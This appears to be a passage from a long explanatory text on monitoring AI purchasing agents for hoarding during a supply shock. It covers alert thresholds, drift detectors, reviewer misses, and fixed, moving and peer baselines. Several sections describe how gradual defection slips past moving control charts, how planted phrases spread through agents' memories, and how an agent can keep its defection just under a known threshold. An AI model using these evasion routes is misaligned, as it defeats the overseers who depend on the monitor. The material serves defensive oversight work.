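Suppose a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. At a defection rate of 0.2%, *K* is 499/20, or about 25, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. The best threshold is then 2.8 in calm conditions and 5.2 in the shock. If the defection rate also rises tenfold, to 2%, *K* falls to 2.45 and the best threshold in the shock falls to 2.9.

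| | Defection rate 0.2% | 0.7% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best threshold, spread 1** | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| **Best threshold, spread 2** | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Whether to relax or tighten the threshold therefore depends on whether the extra noise or the extra defection has the larger effect. With these costs, the defection rate has to reach about 2.2%, eleven times its calm level, to offset a doubling of the noise. The monitor should relax its threshold below that rate and tighten it above.

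In the last column, the extra noise lowers the best threshold. Noise makes every score weaker evidence, so the monitor should rely more on the prior probability that an agent is defecting. When defectors are rare, an agent is probably fine, and the monitor should require a more extreme score before flagging it. But because a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, flagging every agent does less expected harm than flagging none once more than one agent in 21 is defecting. Above that rate, weaker evidence is a reason to flag more agents.

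The oil shortage can produce both cases at once. In the high estimate for the port closure, 10% of the 500 agents that buy cooking oil are defecting, while the rate among the other 9,500 stays at 0.2%. The best threshold is then 1.2 for the oil buyers and 5.2 for everyone else. A single threshold based on the overall rate of 0.7% would be 4.0, which is much too high for the oil buyers and too low for everyone else. If the low estimate is right and nothing has changed, the oil buyers should also have a threshold of 5.2. Their best threshold therefore depends heavily on their defection rate, which the monitor can't estimate precisely.

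If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 20, and the defection rate stays at 0.2%, the monitor's weighted errors total about 72 a day in calm conditions and 337 in the shock, using the best threshold for each condition. With alerts switched off, the total would be 400 in either case, because all 20 defectors would get through. Keeping the calm threshold of 3 during the shock brings the total to 790, so on these numbers an operator who left the settings unchanged out of caution would do worse than one with no alerts.

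That comparison leaves out deterrence, and it reverses if a miss is more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold also depends more on *M* during a shock. Doubling *M*, the weight given to a miss, lowers the best threshold by 0.17 in calm conditions and by 0.69 in the shock. It would be better to agree on *M* beforehand, because people who choose it in a hurry may not realise that they are also choosing the threshold.

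### When the rule gives the wrong threshold

The formula requires the true spread of honest scores, which nobody knows on the first day of a shock. Suppose the spread is 2 but the monitor estimates 1.5. It sets the threshold at 3.8, and the daily loss from its mistakes is 468 instead of the 337 it would be with the correct estimate. If it estimates 2.5, it sets the threshold at 7.0 and the daily loss is 376. Overestimating does less harm here, but only because the monitor has nearly stopped flagging agents, and it catches about one defector a day.

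Even the smaller error assumes that honest scores follow a bell curve, and in a regional shock they may not. Suppose 50 stores near the closed port have no oil at all, and their honest agents place desperate orders with scores of about 10. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they use up the day's reviews on these agents and find almost no defectors. A very high score is then better evidence that a store is near the port than that its agent is cheating. The rule still works if the monitor uses the real likelihood ratio, which would fall again at very high scores, but a single threshold can't account for that fall.

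A monitor that re-estimates the spread from recent data also needs enough cases. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) tested how often common monitoring tools raise alarms when nothing has changed. These tools compare a batch of incoming data with a reference set, so they monitor data streams rather than individual agents. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on about 30,000 census records with 14 features each. Each day, the tools compared a new random batch from the same records with the fixed reference set, so every alarm was false. Singh tested five tools with batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each set-up with five random seeds.

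The population stability index, which banks use widely in credit scoring, did very badly on small batches. It sorts the data into ten bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. At the usual industry threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12.2 days with 150, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. With few records, the bins fill unevenly by chance, which raises the index.

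The tools with the fewest false alarms did not always detect real changes. Singh also shifted the ages in the data gradually by up to 20 years and counted the days on which each tool detected the shift. With batches of 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected it on 90% of days and gave only 0.2 false alarms a month on stable data. Maximum mean discrepancy gave equally few false alarms but never detected the shift. When the shift was only five years, even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on just 30% of days.

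Singh also claims that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many of them, greatly reduced false alarms, but in his detailed results the corrected and uncorrected false-alarm counts are identical at every batch size. He also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036. The result for the population stability index doesn't depend on the correction and is large enough to take seriously. For the oil shortage, it means a monitor should be wary of a new spread estimated from one region's orders on one morning. The study includes no sudden shock, so it provides little evidence of how these tools behave in one.

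Defection won't always add 4 to an agent's score, either. At a threshold of 5.2 in the shock, the monitor flags about one of the 20 defectors if defection adds 2, five if it adds 4, and 18 if it adds 8. A shortage that makes hoarding more profitable may tempt agents to hoard more, which could make them easier to catch. If the size of defection doubles along with the noise, the monitor can separate defectors from other agents as well as it did before the shock. But an agent that knows the threshold can choose a smaller amount, and then these figures no longer apply.

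Defection that lasts several days is easier to find if honest behaviour varies randomly from day to day. The average of four daily scores then has half the spread of a single score, so during the shock it separates honest and defecting agents as well as one day's score does in calm conditions. Defectors keep gaining during the four days it takes to collect those scores. But honest adaptation often lasts several days too. An agent that has switched to a distant supplier will look unusual every day, so averaging its scores will only make it stand out more reliably.

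A false alarm also does more harm as the queue grows. If the monitor holds every flagged order until someone has reviewed it, 681 alerts and 50 reviews leave a backlog of 631 on the first evening, and another 681 alerts arrive the next day. Some honest stores will wait for weeks, so a fixed *F* that is reasonable while reviewers keep up becomes much too low when they fall behind.

When reviews are scarce, ranking agents by the probability that they are defecting makes more sense than comparing their scores with a threshold. In the high estimate for the port closure, an oil buyer with a score of 3 has a 23% chance of being a defector, while a rice buyer with a score of 6 has a 10% chance. If the possible harm is similar, monitors should review the oil buyer first, although sorting by score would put it far behind the rice buyer.

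### Reviewers miss more when true cases are rare

All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise every defector they examine. The shock makes that less likely because it fills their queue with false alarms. In the example, 56% of the cases they read in calm conditions are defectors. In the shock, the same threshold lowers this to 2%, and tightening the threshold to 2 lowers it to 1%. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a project that built a test platform for studying security analysts, reports a similar problem in network security, where intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%.

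Psychologists have tested a very similar drop in laboratory searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for targets in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the reviewers in the example behaved the same way, tightening the threshold to 2 would leave them with about one real catch every three days.

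Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this in people who had just learned to screen luggage. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which readers missed 30% of cancers when the images were mixed into their normal clinical work and 12% of the same cancers when the experimenters made cancers common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. That is relevant to a monitor whose reviewers know what hoarding looks like but have almost never seen, say, two agents splitting an order to hide it.

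However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses occurred because people responded too hastily. They knew they had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong button, and they corrected the mistake when given the chance. An undo option in the review tool would be an inexpensive precaution, though it cannot help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

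The explanations for the remaining misses suggest different remedies. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually report fewer real targets and fewer false ones, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence and stop searching sooner. In the terms used here, reviewers relax a threshold of their own that isn't recorded in any settings. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people online with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and regularly asked whether their attention had drifted. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

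Several remedies have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at. Adding known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When they added 50 extra trials with feedback to a block of 250, the students found more of the real targets and gave no more false alarms. Spreading the extra trials through the block worked about as well as putting them together in the middle. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials matched the kind being searched for. Airports in many countries already project fake weapons into luggage scans, mainly to train and test their staff.

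A monitor could do the same by adding made-up cases of hoarding to the review queue. Suppose these take up five of the 50 daily reviews, and reviewers read the highest-scoring cases first. Dropping the five lowest-scoring real cases loses about one defector every four days. If reviewers would otherwise miss 30% of the defectors they review, adding the made-up cases increases the number caught only if it lowers that miss rate below about 27%. However, the students in Becker and colleagues' study looked at letters for a few seconds, which is a different task from reading an order history. The closest evidence on AI agents is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused a dangerous command less often after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic did not test whether made-up cases would have kept them alert.

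## Deciding what counts as normal behaviour while conditions change

Outside the constructed example, a monitor has to estimate the mean and spread of honest scores from a *baseline*, the past or peer behaviour it treats as normal. It can set the baseline once (a *fixed* baseline), keep re-estimating it from recent data (a *moving* baseline), or compare each agent with others facing the same shock.

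In the oil shortage, a fixed baseline flags every store that changed supplier for as long as the port stays closed. A moving baseline eventually stops flagging those stores, but it also stops flagging the hoarder. Comparison with peers can distinguish the hoarder from those stores, but only under conditions that AI agents may not meet.

### How a control chart reacts to a sudden shift

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine goes wrong, and the same rule works for an agent's orders. The monitor picks a *reference window* of past readings, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and raises an alarm when a new reading falls outside

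μ ± *k*σ.

The number *k* is the alert threshold. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, *k* = 3 gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of days when the window is long. With a window of only 20 days, the rate rises to about 0.9% because the estimates of the mean and spread are less certain. For 10,000 honest agents with a chart each, that means about 27 false alarms a day with a long window and 86 with a 20-day window, before any shock.

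A fixed baseline always uses the same window, such as the 20 days before the shock, while a moving baseline uses the latest 20 days. Suppose a store's agent normally orders 100 cases of oil a day, give or take 10, and honestly raises its orders to 150 when the port closes. The table shows how many standard deviations the agent's new average order is above each window's mean. Any value above 3 raises an alarm.

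| Day of the shock | Fixed window | Moving window of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 5 | 0 |

The fixed chart raises an alarm nearly every day until someone resets it. The moving chart raises one on the first day, has roughly an even chance of raising another on the second, and then mostly stops. It stops partly because the mean of the window climbs towards 150, and partly because a window that contains both 100s and 150s has a much larger spread (about 27 at the halfway point), which makes the new orders look less unusual.

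A hoarder's agent orders 190 cases from the first day, 50 of the extra 90 for the same honest reason and 40 to hoard. On the fixed chart this agent reads 9 and the honest agent reads 5, so the monitor flags both. On the moving chart both read 0 after three weeks, so the monitor flags neither. When the port reopens, the honest agent goes back to 100 cases, reads −5 and sets off an alarm, while the hoarder's agent sets off none if it keeps ordering 190.

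All this happens because the monitor takes each agent's baseline from that agent's own history. If it instead re-estimated a single baseline from all 10,000 agents together, the 20 defectors in the constructed example would raise the average score by only 0.008, too little to make their behaviour look normal.

### A test with agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt) provides the most direct comparison of fixed and moving baselines on AI agents. It simulates a community of five agents running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. Each agent starts with its own ten questions and answers in a memory store. Only two of the ten answers ever change, so 10 of the community's 50 questions have changing answers. An agent receives updates only for its own two changing questions and has to learn everything else by asking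 the others. In each round it picks another agent at random and asks it five questions, favouring questions it has not asked recently.

Helm and colleagues first checked whether the agents needed to keep learning. Agents that kept their old answers did almost perfectly on the fixed questions but fell to about 20% on the changing ones, roughly what an agent would score from the two in ten questions whose answers it receives directly. Agents that gave more weight to recent memories did much better, though less steadily. So an owner who needs the agents to stay useful as the world changes cannot keep the baseline valid by stopping them from learning.

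The monitor asks every agent the same questions in each round and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It measures how far apart the answers are for every pair of agents and times, then reduces these distances to one reading per round for the whole community. It tracks that reading on a control chart.

With fixed limits calculated from rounds 100 to 300, the community drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although no agent was defecting. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 rounds followed the drift and produced few alarms.

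From round 400, one agent began to defect by sometimes replying with a planted phrase instead of an answer, and eventually it did so half the time. When it reached that rate within 10 rounds, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the limits rose along with the readings and the chart mostly raised none. The gradual defector also did more lasting harm. The honest agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level than after the fast defection, when it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

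Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison in 100 simulated runs for each of three conditions: no defector, a fast defector (this time over 100 rounds) and a slow one. The slow defector caused fewer alarms than the fast one whether *k* was 2, 3 or 5, and at 5 the alarm rate was almost the same as with no defector. To save money, they replaced the language model in these runs with a simple program, so the results strictly apply only to that program. They set it to repeat the planted phrase about as often as honest gpt-4o-mini agents had (roughly 80% of the time), and it behaved much like the real agents in a side-by-side comparison.

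The same program also simulated much larger communities. In one with 100,000 agents, each able to contact about 1,000 others, 100 gradual defectors got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the honest agents. The moving chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without defectors. The chart did somewhat better in other set-ups. With only 50 questions in circulation, a single defector's phrase reached every honest agent, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in communities of 1,000 or more.

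None of these simulations includes an environmental shock in the sense used here. The changing answers update at random moments, so the community changes only gradually, and the agent with the planted phrase gains nothing from it. The results are good evidence that moving baselines miss slow changes, but any implications for a port closure have to be derived from the mathematics.

### Why a moving baseline goes quiet

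A chart's alarm depends only on (*x* − μ)/σ, where *x* is the new reading. If a shift adds 50 to the new reading and to every reading in the window, it also adds 50 to μ, so *x* − μ doesn't change. Once every reading in the window comes from after the shift, the alarm rate is the same as it was before. A change in spread also cancels if the readings still follow a bell curve, because it multiplies *x* − μ and σ by the same factor.

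A moving chart can detect a lasting change only while its window still contains days from before the change. If an agent starts to defect on the day the port closes, the chart gives a warning only in the first few days, when honest agents are also setting off alarms and reviewers have the least time.

For this period, Helm and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the window's spread stays the same. Under that approximation, the alarm in the oil example would last about eight days. Accounting for the wider spread shortens this to about two days. A 200-day window would extend that to about two weeks, for both honest agents and defectors.

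A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up small deviations from a baseline over time, has the same problem. If the baseline moves, the chart stops adding to the total once the baseline window falls entirely after the shift. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the chart then adds up legitimate drift too.

Helm and colleagues also prove that gradual defection can shift a community's behaviour by a given amount while keeping the chance of an alarm as close to normal as one likes. A moving chart compares today only with the recent past, so a series of small changes never registers as a large one. The proof applies to shifts up to a certain size and requires enough defecting agents. It also depends on assumptions about how defection affects the readings, which they state but do not derive from their simulations.

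From this, the paper infers a trade-off between learning and security. A good monitor would detect hostile drift and raise no extra alarms when agents respond to real change. The paper proves that a moving baseline misses some hostile drift, and that a fixed baseline cannot tolerate honest change, since an honest shift of more than *k* standard deviations sets off an alarm almost every time. It only conjectures that no monitoring procedure can do both against every adversary. The abstract makes a stronger claim, concluding that either the agents cannot learn or the system is open to adversaries.

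Moving baselines perform worse in a sudden shock than the trade-off implies. In the oil example, the moving chart flags the honest agent on the first day and misses the hoarder from the third day onwards, so it makes both kinds of error.

The conjecture is very plausible for a monitor that looks only at behaviour. If honest adaptation and hoarding lead to identical orders, no analysis of the orders can tell them apart. But a monitor can also look up how much oil the failed supplier used to deliver to each store, or send someone to count the cases in the stockroom. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even if the monitor can also read an agent's reasoning and tool calls, though they call this an open question.

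Several other limits matter for anyone who wants to use these results:

- The proofs treat readings under normal conditions as independent of one another, which the researchers say is untrue in practice and even in their own simulation.
- The agents only look up and repeat answers. They all use the same model, do no planning, and face a defector that does not react to the monitor.
- The chart covers the whole community, so an alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. A separate chart for each agent would, but with 10,000 charts there would be dozens of false alarms on an ordinary day.
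- The method places all rounds on one map after the run is over. A live monitor would have to fix the map from an early reference period, and an agent that was already defecting then would help to define normal.

### Keeping baselines that move at different speeds

The simplest response is to keep two baselines for each store. When the monitor confirms the port closure, it saves a copy of the store's current baseline and keeps updating the original. It uses the moving baseline to decide which orders raise an alarm each day, and the gap between the two shows how much has changed since the shock began. After three weeks that gap is 50 cases for the honest store and 90 for the hoarder. A reviewer can then ask whether losing the supplier justifies each store's increase, such as 50 more cases a day, and doesn't have to clear the same alarm every morning. Auditors can later use the list of gaps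 to see which shifts the moving baseline now counts as normal.

Using two baselines does not remove the limit that Helm and colleagues describe, because somebody still has to judge whether the gap reflects honest behaviour. But that judgement now uses facts about the shock, and the gap cannot vanish just because time has passed. Running different kinds of chart on the same readings should also help. Helm and colleagues think that combining an ordinary moving chart with a moving CUSUM may leave fewer ways to evade both.

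Other proposals for monitoring AI systems tend to start from a fixed reference. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging how far an agent's inputs have drifted from a "golden baseline". During a port closure, the inputs of every store that sells oil would drift from that baseline at once. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that checks whether an agent is drifting from its intended behaviour, also starts with a fixed set of examples. However, users mark each alert as right or wrong, and the tool proposes a revised set, which has to go through the same evaluation as the old one before it can take effect.

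An approval step of this kind would suit a supermarket chain, which could approve a new baseline for oil orders near the port and keep the existing one for rice. But users mostly correct what has raised an alert, so defection that never raised one can enter the new baseline unreviewed.

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects groups of AI agents against attackers who slip malicious instructions into the agents' messages, tools or memories. The system automatically updates one model of attacks and another of normal behaviour, and it updates the attack model ten times as fast. The idea is that attackers change their methods quickly while honest agents change slowly, so a slow-learning model of normal behaviour is less likely to learn to treat an attack as normal.

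They tested the system over 100 rounds with agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. Conditions were stable for the first 30 rounds. Over the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour also drifted. The last 30 rounds introduced types of attack that were new to the system. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one of the benchmarks, in which attackers try to mislead agents answering common-sense questions.

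| Detector | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector on this test, never updated | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| The same detector, updated at a single speed | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

OpenEvoShield has other parts that these rivals lack, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the two speeds. A better comparison is with a version of OpenEvoShield that sets both speeds equal. In the middle phase, equal speeds raised the share of successful attacks from 13.1% to 18.2% and the share of honest agents wrongly flagged from 4.2% to 7.2%. These percentages come from a separate set of results and are lower overall. In the last phase, equal speeds raised false alarms from 4.8% to 8.5%.

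One of the case studies comes close to disguised defection during a shock. In round 55, the honest agents got two new tools, which abruptly changed their behaviour, and an attacker began flooding the group's memory with misleading content. The single-speed detector wrongly flagged 18.3% of honest agents and missed the attack. OpenEvoShield kept false alarms at about 4%, and its rate of successful defence recovered from 72.1% to 87.4% within six rounds. But Zhang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate how the system works, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would do as well.

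The published speeds are also odd. In each round, the normal baseline moves one ten-thousandth of the way towards the latest data. Over all 100 rounds it would cover about 1% of the distance, so it is almost fixed. The speed rises to nearly four times that level in the case study, but the baseline would still barely have moved in six rounds. Zhang and colleagues credit the baseline's adjustment with keeping false alarms low. If the published speeds are correct, some other part of the system must have been mostly responsible, perhaps the small language model that scores whether a conversation looks normal.

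The fast half of the system would be even harder to use in an emergency. It learns in every round from correct labels of whether an attack occurred. A monitor in the oil shortage gets such labels only from completed reviews, and it has too few of those. The attackers in the tests also follow a script, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers that adapt to the defence for future work.

### Testing whether an individual agent has changed

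A monitor can also test each agent directly for change between two dates. Bridgeford and Helm (2026) did this in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, using the Covid-19 pandemic as the shock. They built 99 agents from one small language model and gave each a database of tweets by one member of the US Congress. They then questioned every agent for each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, using only the tweets available by that date.

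The test measures how far an agent's answers have moved between two dates. To check whether chance could explain that distance, it pools the answers, randomly reassigns them to the two dates many times, and counts how often the reassigned groups are as far apart as the real ones. Each agent answered every question 25 times per date, which gave the test plenty of answers to work with.

The choice of questions is the most useful idea here for a monitor. One set of 100 was about public health, another about general politics, and a third about candy and chocolate. The pandemic should have affected the first set most and the third hardly at all, so changes in the third would indicate general drift. Answers on public health changed most in the two years after the pandemic began, and the closer a date was to that period, the larger the change tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.51, *p* = 0.014).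 The correlation was weaker for politics (0.34, *p* = 0.11) and near zero for candy and chocolate (0.01).

For the purchasing agents, the equivalent is to test orders for products that the port closure should not affect. If an agent's rice orders changed along with its oil orders, the closure doesn't explain the change in rice. The test cannot identify an agent that hoards only oil, because every honest agent's oil orders have changed too, and Bridgeford and Helm say their method shows that behaviour has changed but not why. In simulations, it wrongly reported a change for 5% to 10% of agents that had not changed. Among 10,000 agents, that would be 500 to 1,000 false alarms per comparison, so a monitor that can review 50 cases a day could use the test to rank cases but not to flag them.

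A shock can also make a baseline useless by changing what there is to measure. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts how often an agent calls each tool found in the detector's training data. If the agent uses only new tools, every count is zero and the detector has nothing to assess. A chart of orders from each of last year's suppliers would fail the same way if stores switched to new suppliers. The study's alternative uses features that don't depend on specific tools, such as the length of a run, the variety of tools and the share of actions that change something. A purchasing monitor could likewise record order size relative to sales, or the share of stock that a store reports to the others.

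*DriftGuard* (2026) looks for harmful changes in an agent's memory without relying on its past behaviour. It compares pairs of counterfactual trajectories, which are alternative versions of how the same task could go, checking first whether the next action differs and then whether the difference affects security or the outcome of the task. A supermarket chain could borrow the idea by giving a clean copy of its purchasing agent the same stock levels, prices and news as the suspect one and comparing their orders. Because the clean copy also receives the news that the port has closed, its orders would include honest adaptation to the closure. The comparison would reveal an agent that has picked up bad habits or altered instructions, but not a tendency to hoard that comes from the underlying model, since the copy would have it too.

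### Comparing agents with peers under the same shock

Economists worked out the case for peer comparison when they studied how to pay people. An employer who cannot observe effort sees only output, which also depends on conditions that nobody controls. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that judging workers against each other is useful only because it provides information. If a bad harvest lowers every farmhand's output, the employer can tell from the average how bad the harvest was and judge each farmhand against that average. If the workers share no such conditions, comparing them only adds noise.

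*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) restates the result in terms of peers' output, which is valuable insofar as it filters out common shocks. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz see an advantage in pay based on relative performance because it adjusts automatically when the environment changes for everyone, and they prefer it to judging people individually when the environment is very uncertain. A monitor needs a baseline that adjusts in the same way on the first day of a shock, when it has no time to re-estimate anything. The British firms that compared trades with a market index in 2020 were using a simple baseline of this kind.

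For the purchasing agents, the monitor would first group the stores by *exposure*, meaning how hard the port closure hits them. It could use their distance from the port, the share of their oil that came from the failed supplier, and their stock on the day it closed. It would then calculate

adjusted score = own score − median score of stores with similar exposure.

The median is better than the mean here because a few extreme orders barely move it.

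In the constructed example, the shock doubles the standard deviation of honest scores from 1 to 2, which raises the variance from 1 to 4. How much peer comparison helps depends on how much of the added variance of 3 comes from differences in exposure. If all of it does, subtracting the peer median brings the standard deviation back to 1, and the monitor flags 84% of defectors at the old false-alarm rate, the same share as in calm conditions. If half of it does, the remaining variance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58. To keep the old false-alarm rate, the monitor then has to set the threshold at 3 × 1.58 = 4.7, and it flags only about 32% of defectors.

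| Share of added variance that exposure explains | Spread that remains | Threshold for 13 false alarms a day | Defectors flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Half | 1.6 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 1.3 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.1 | 3.4 | 14 |
| All | 1.0 | 3.0 | 17 |

Most of the benefit comes from removing the last part of the variance, so the groups are worth choosing carefully. But removing even half the variance doubles the number of defectors caught, with no extra false alarms.

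Peer comparison also works for the 50 stores near the port whose honest agents all scored about 10 because they had run out of oil. Compared with each other, those agents score about 0, and a hoarder among them scores 4 higher.

The peer groups can't be too small. Random variation in the median lowers detection from 84% to about 77% with ten peers and about 70% with five, even if exposure explains everything. A narrow group matches exposure more closely but has a noisier median, so the choice of group size is a compromise.

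It should also define the groups from records that predate the shock, so that an agent can't hide a large order by reporting a supplier failure and joining the badly affected group.

### When peers are a bad guide

Honest agents can differ from their peers for good reasons. The first store to find a new supplier will look strange when a monitor compares it with stores still waiting for the old one, and flagging it penalises behaviour the chain needs. In the earlier example of a possible Suez disruption, honest agents could reasonably choose either a 4-week or a 12-week contract. If most choose 4 weeks, the median is 4 weeks, and the careful minority who chose 12 look deviant.

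A more serious problem is that the peers may be defecting too. Suppose exposure explains all the added variance and the monitor flags adjusted scores above 3. If 10% of a large group defects, the median rises by only 0.14 and the monitor flags about 80% of the defectors. If 40% defect, the median rises by almost 1 and the monitor flags about half of them. If 60% defect, the median lies among the defectors and the monitor flags only about 2% of them. The honest agents' orders then look unusual, with scores about 3 below normal. If every agent in the group hoards, they all look normal.

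Human workers usually have to coordinate for most of them to break the same rule in the same week, but purchasing agents may not. A chain would probably give all its stores the same model with much the same instructions, and copies of one model can respond to a situation in nearly the same way. In the energy experiment described earlier, the four copies of one model nearly always drained their reserve together when it refilled slowest, so comparing them with each other would have revealed nothing unusual. An instruction to keep the shelves full whatever happens, sent to every store on the same morning, could have a similar effect. Peer comparison filters out everything the agents have in common, including the effects of the port closure and any shared inclination to hoard.

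The comparison is even weaker when agents learn from each other, because one defector can change how honest agents behave. Helm and colleagues prove that the gradual defection they describe also shifts the average behaviour of the honest agents, and in their simulation honest agents repeated the planted phrase after finding it in their memories. If purchasing agents share tips for getting through a shortage, "order double and report half" could spread from one store to its whole peer group and shift the peer median.

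Using several models would help, because the monitor could then compare stores that run on one model with equally exposed stores that run on another. If all the agents on one model order more than the others, something about that model is the likely cause, although not necessarily hoarding. This comparison works only if the chain assigned models to stores more or less at random. If the large city stores all got the same model, the monitor cannot tell whether the model or the location explains the difference.

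The monitor should also check the behaviour of the group as a whole, which peer comparison ignores. A control chart on total oil orders would show the jump, but honest adaptation also causes a jump, so it is better to compare quantities that should add up. Suppose that in the first week of the closure the stores start with 4,000 cases between them, receive 12,000 and sell 9,000. They should have 7,000 left. If their agents report 4,000 to the sharing arrangement, 3,000 cases are unaccounted for, even if each store looks normal compared with its neighbours.

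## Setting thresholds and review order when agents can anticipate them

In the constructed example, a defecting agent adds 4 to its score whatever the monitor does. A real agent, or its owner, may notice where the threshold is and take a little less to stay below it.

Suppose an agent gains in proportion to how much defection raises its score, and loses that gain whenever the monitor flags it. At the calm threshold of 3, an agent that adds 4 to its score escapes 16% of the time and keeps 0.6 on average. It does best by adding 2.35, which lets it escape 74% of the time and keep 1.7 on average. When the shock doubles the spread of scores and the monitor relaxes the threshold to 5.2, the agent does best by adding 4.1, which lets it keep 2.9 on average. The 5.2 threshold minimised the harm from errors when defectors never adjusted, but it lets an agent that anticipates it keep two-thirds more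 on average than in calm conditions.

Leaving the threshold at 3 during the shock wouldn't stop this, because a threshold of 3 would still produce far more alerts than reviewers can read. If they read the highest scores first, they still stop at about 5.2, so the agent faces the same limit as before. If they pick at random, a flagged agent has a 7% chance of being reviewed and may as well take as much as it can.

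An agent can also end up just below the threshold without reasoning about it, if its owner keeps copying the settings of the most successful stores.

### Committing to a rule first

Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg game, after an economist who in 1934 described a market where a dominant firm moves first and a smaller one responds. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* how to solve such a game backwards. You work out the follower's best response to each move the leader could make, then pick the move whose response leaves the leader best off.

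The monitor commits to a rule first, and the agent then chooses whether, when and how to defect. The monitor should therefore judge a threshold by the harm that remains after agents have adjusted to it. Last month's catches are a poor guide to how a new threshold will perform, because they show how agents responded to the old one.

The monitor also has to keep its commitment. If the written plan is to tighten scrutiny in a shortage, but the operator relaxes it whenever the queue grows, well-informed agents will ignore the plan and respond to the operator's habit.

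### A threshold that follows the damage

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to attacks on physical systems such as water networks. Its detector accumulates evidence over time, so a lower threshold catches an attack sooner but raises more false alarms. The attacker knows the threshold, chooses the hour to start, and continues until the detector catches the attack.

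Suppose a threshold gives a false-alarm rate *FP* per hour and a detection delay of δ hours. If investigating a false alarm costs *C* and the attack starts in hour *s* of a period of *T* hours, the defender loses

*C* × *FP* × *T* + the damage done from hour *s* to hour *s* + δ.

The attacker picks the starting hour *s* that does the most damage. To find the best fixed threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues try every possible delay, find the worst starting hour for each, add the losses from false alarms, and keep the delay with the lowest total.

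The threshold can also vary from hour to hour, at a cost for each change. The calculation starts by capping the damage that any attack may do. Working backwards from the last hour, it finds the lowest-cost schedule of thresholds that keeps every possible attack under the cap. It repeats this for every cap and selects the one with the lowest total. The cap matters because the attacker can move to another hour, so tightening at the worst hour helps only until some other hour becomes the best one to attack.

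In the water example, the damage from an undetected attack rises and falls with hourly demand over a single day. The table compares the two solutions when each false alarm carries a penalty of 8 and each threshold change a penalty of 10.

| | Fixed threshold | Varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 6 hours all day | 23 hours until hour 11, then 1 hour until hour 15, then 3 hours for most of the evening |
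| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 83 | 100 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

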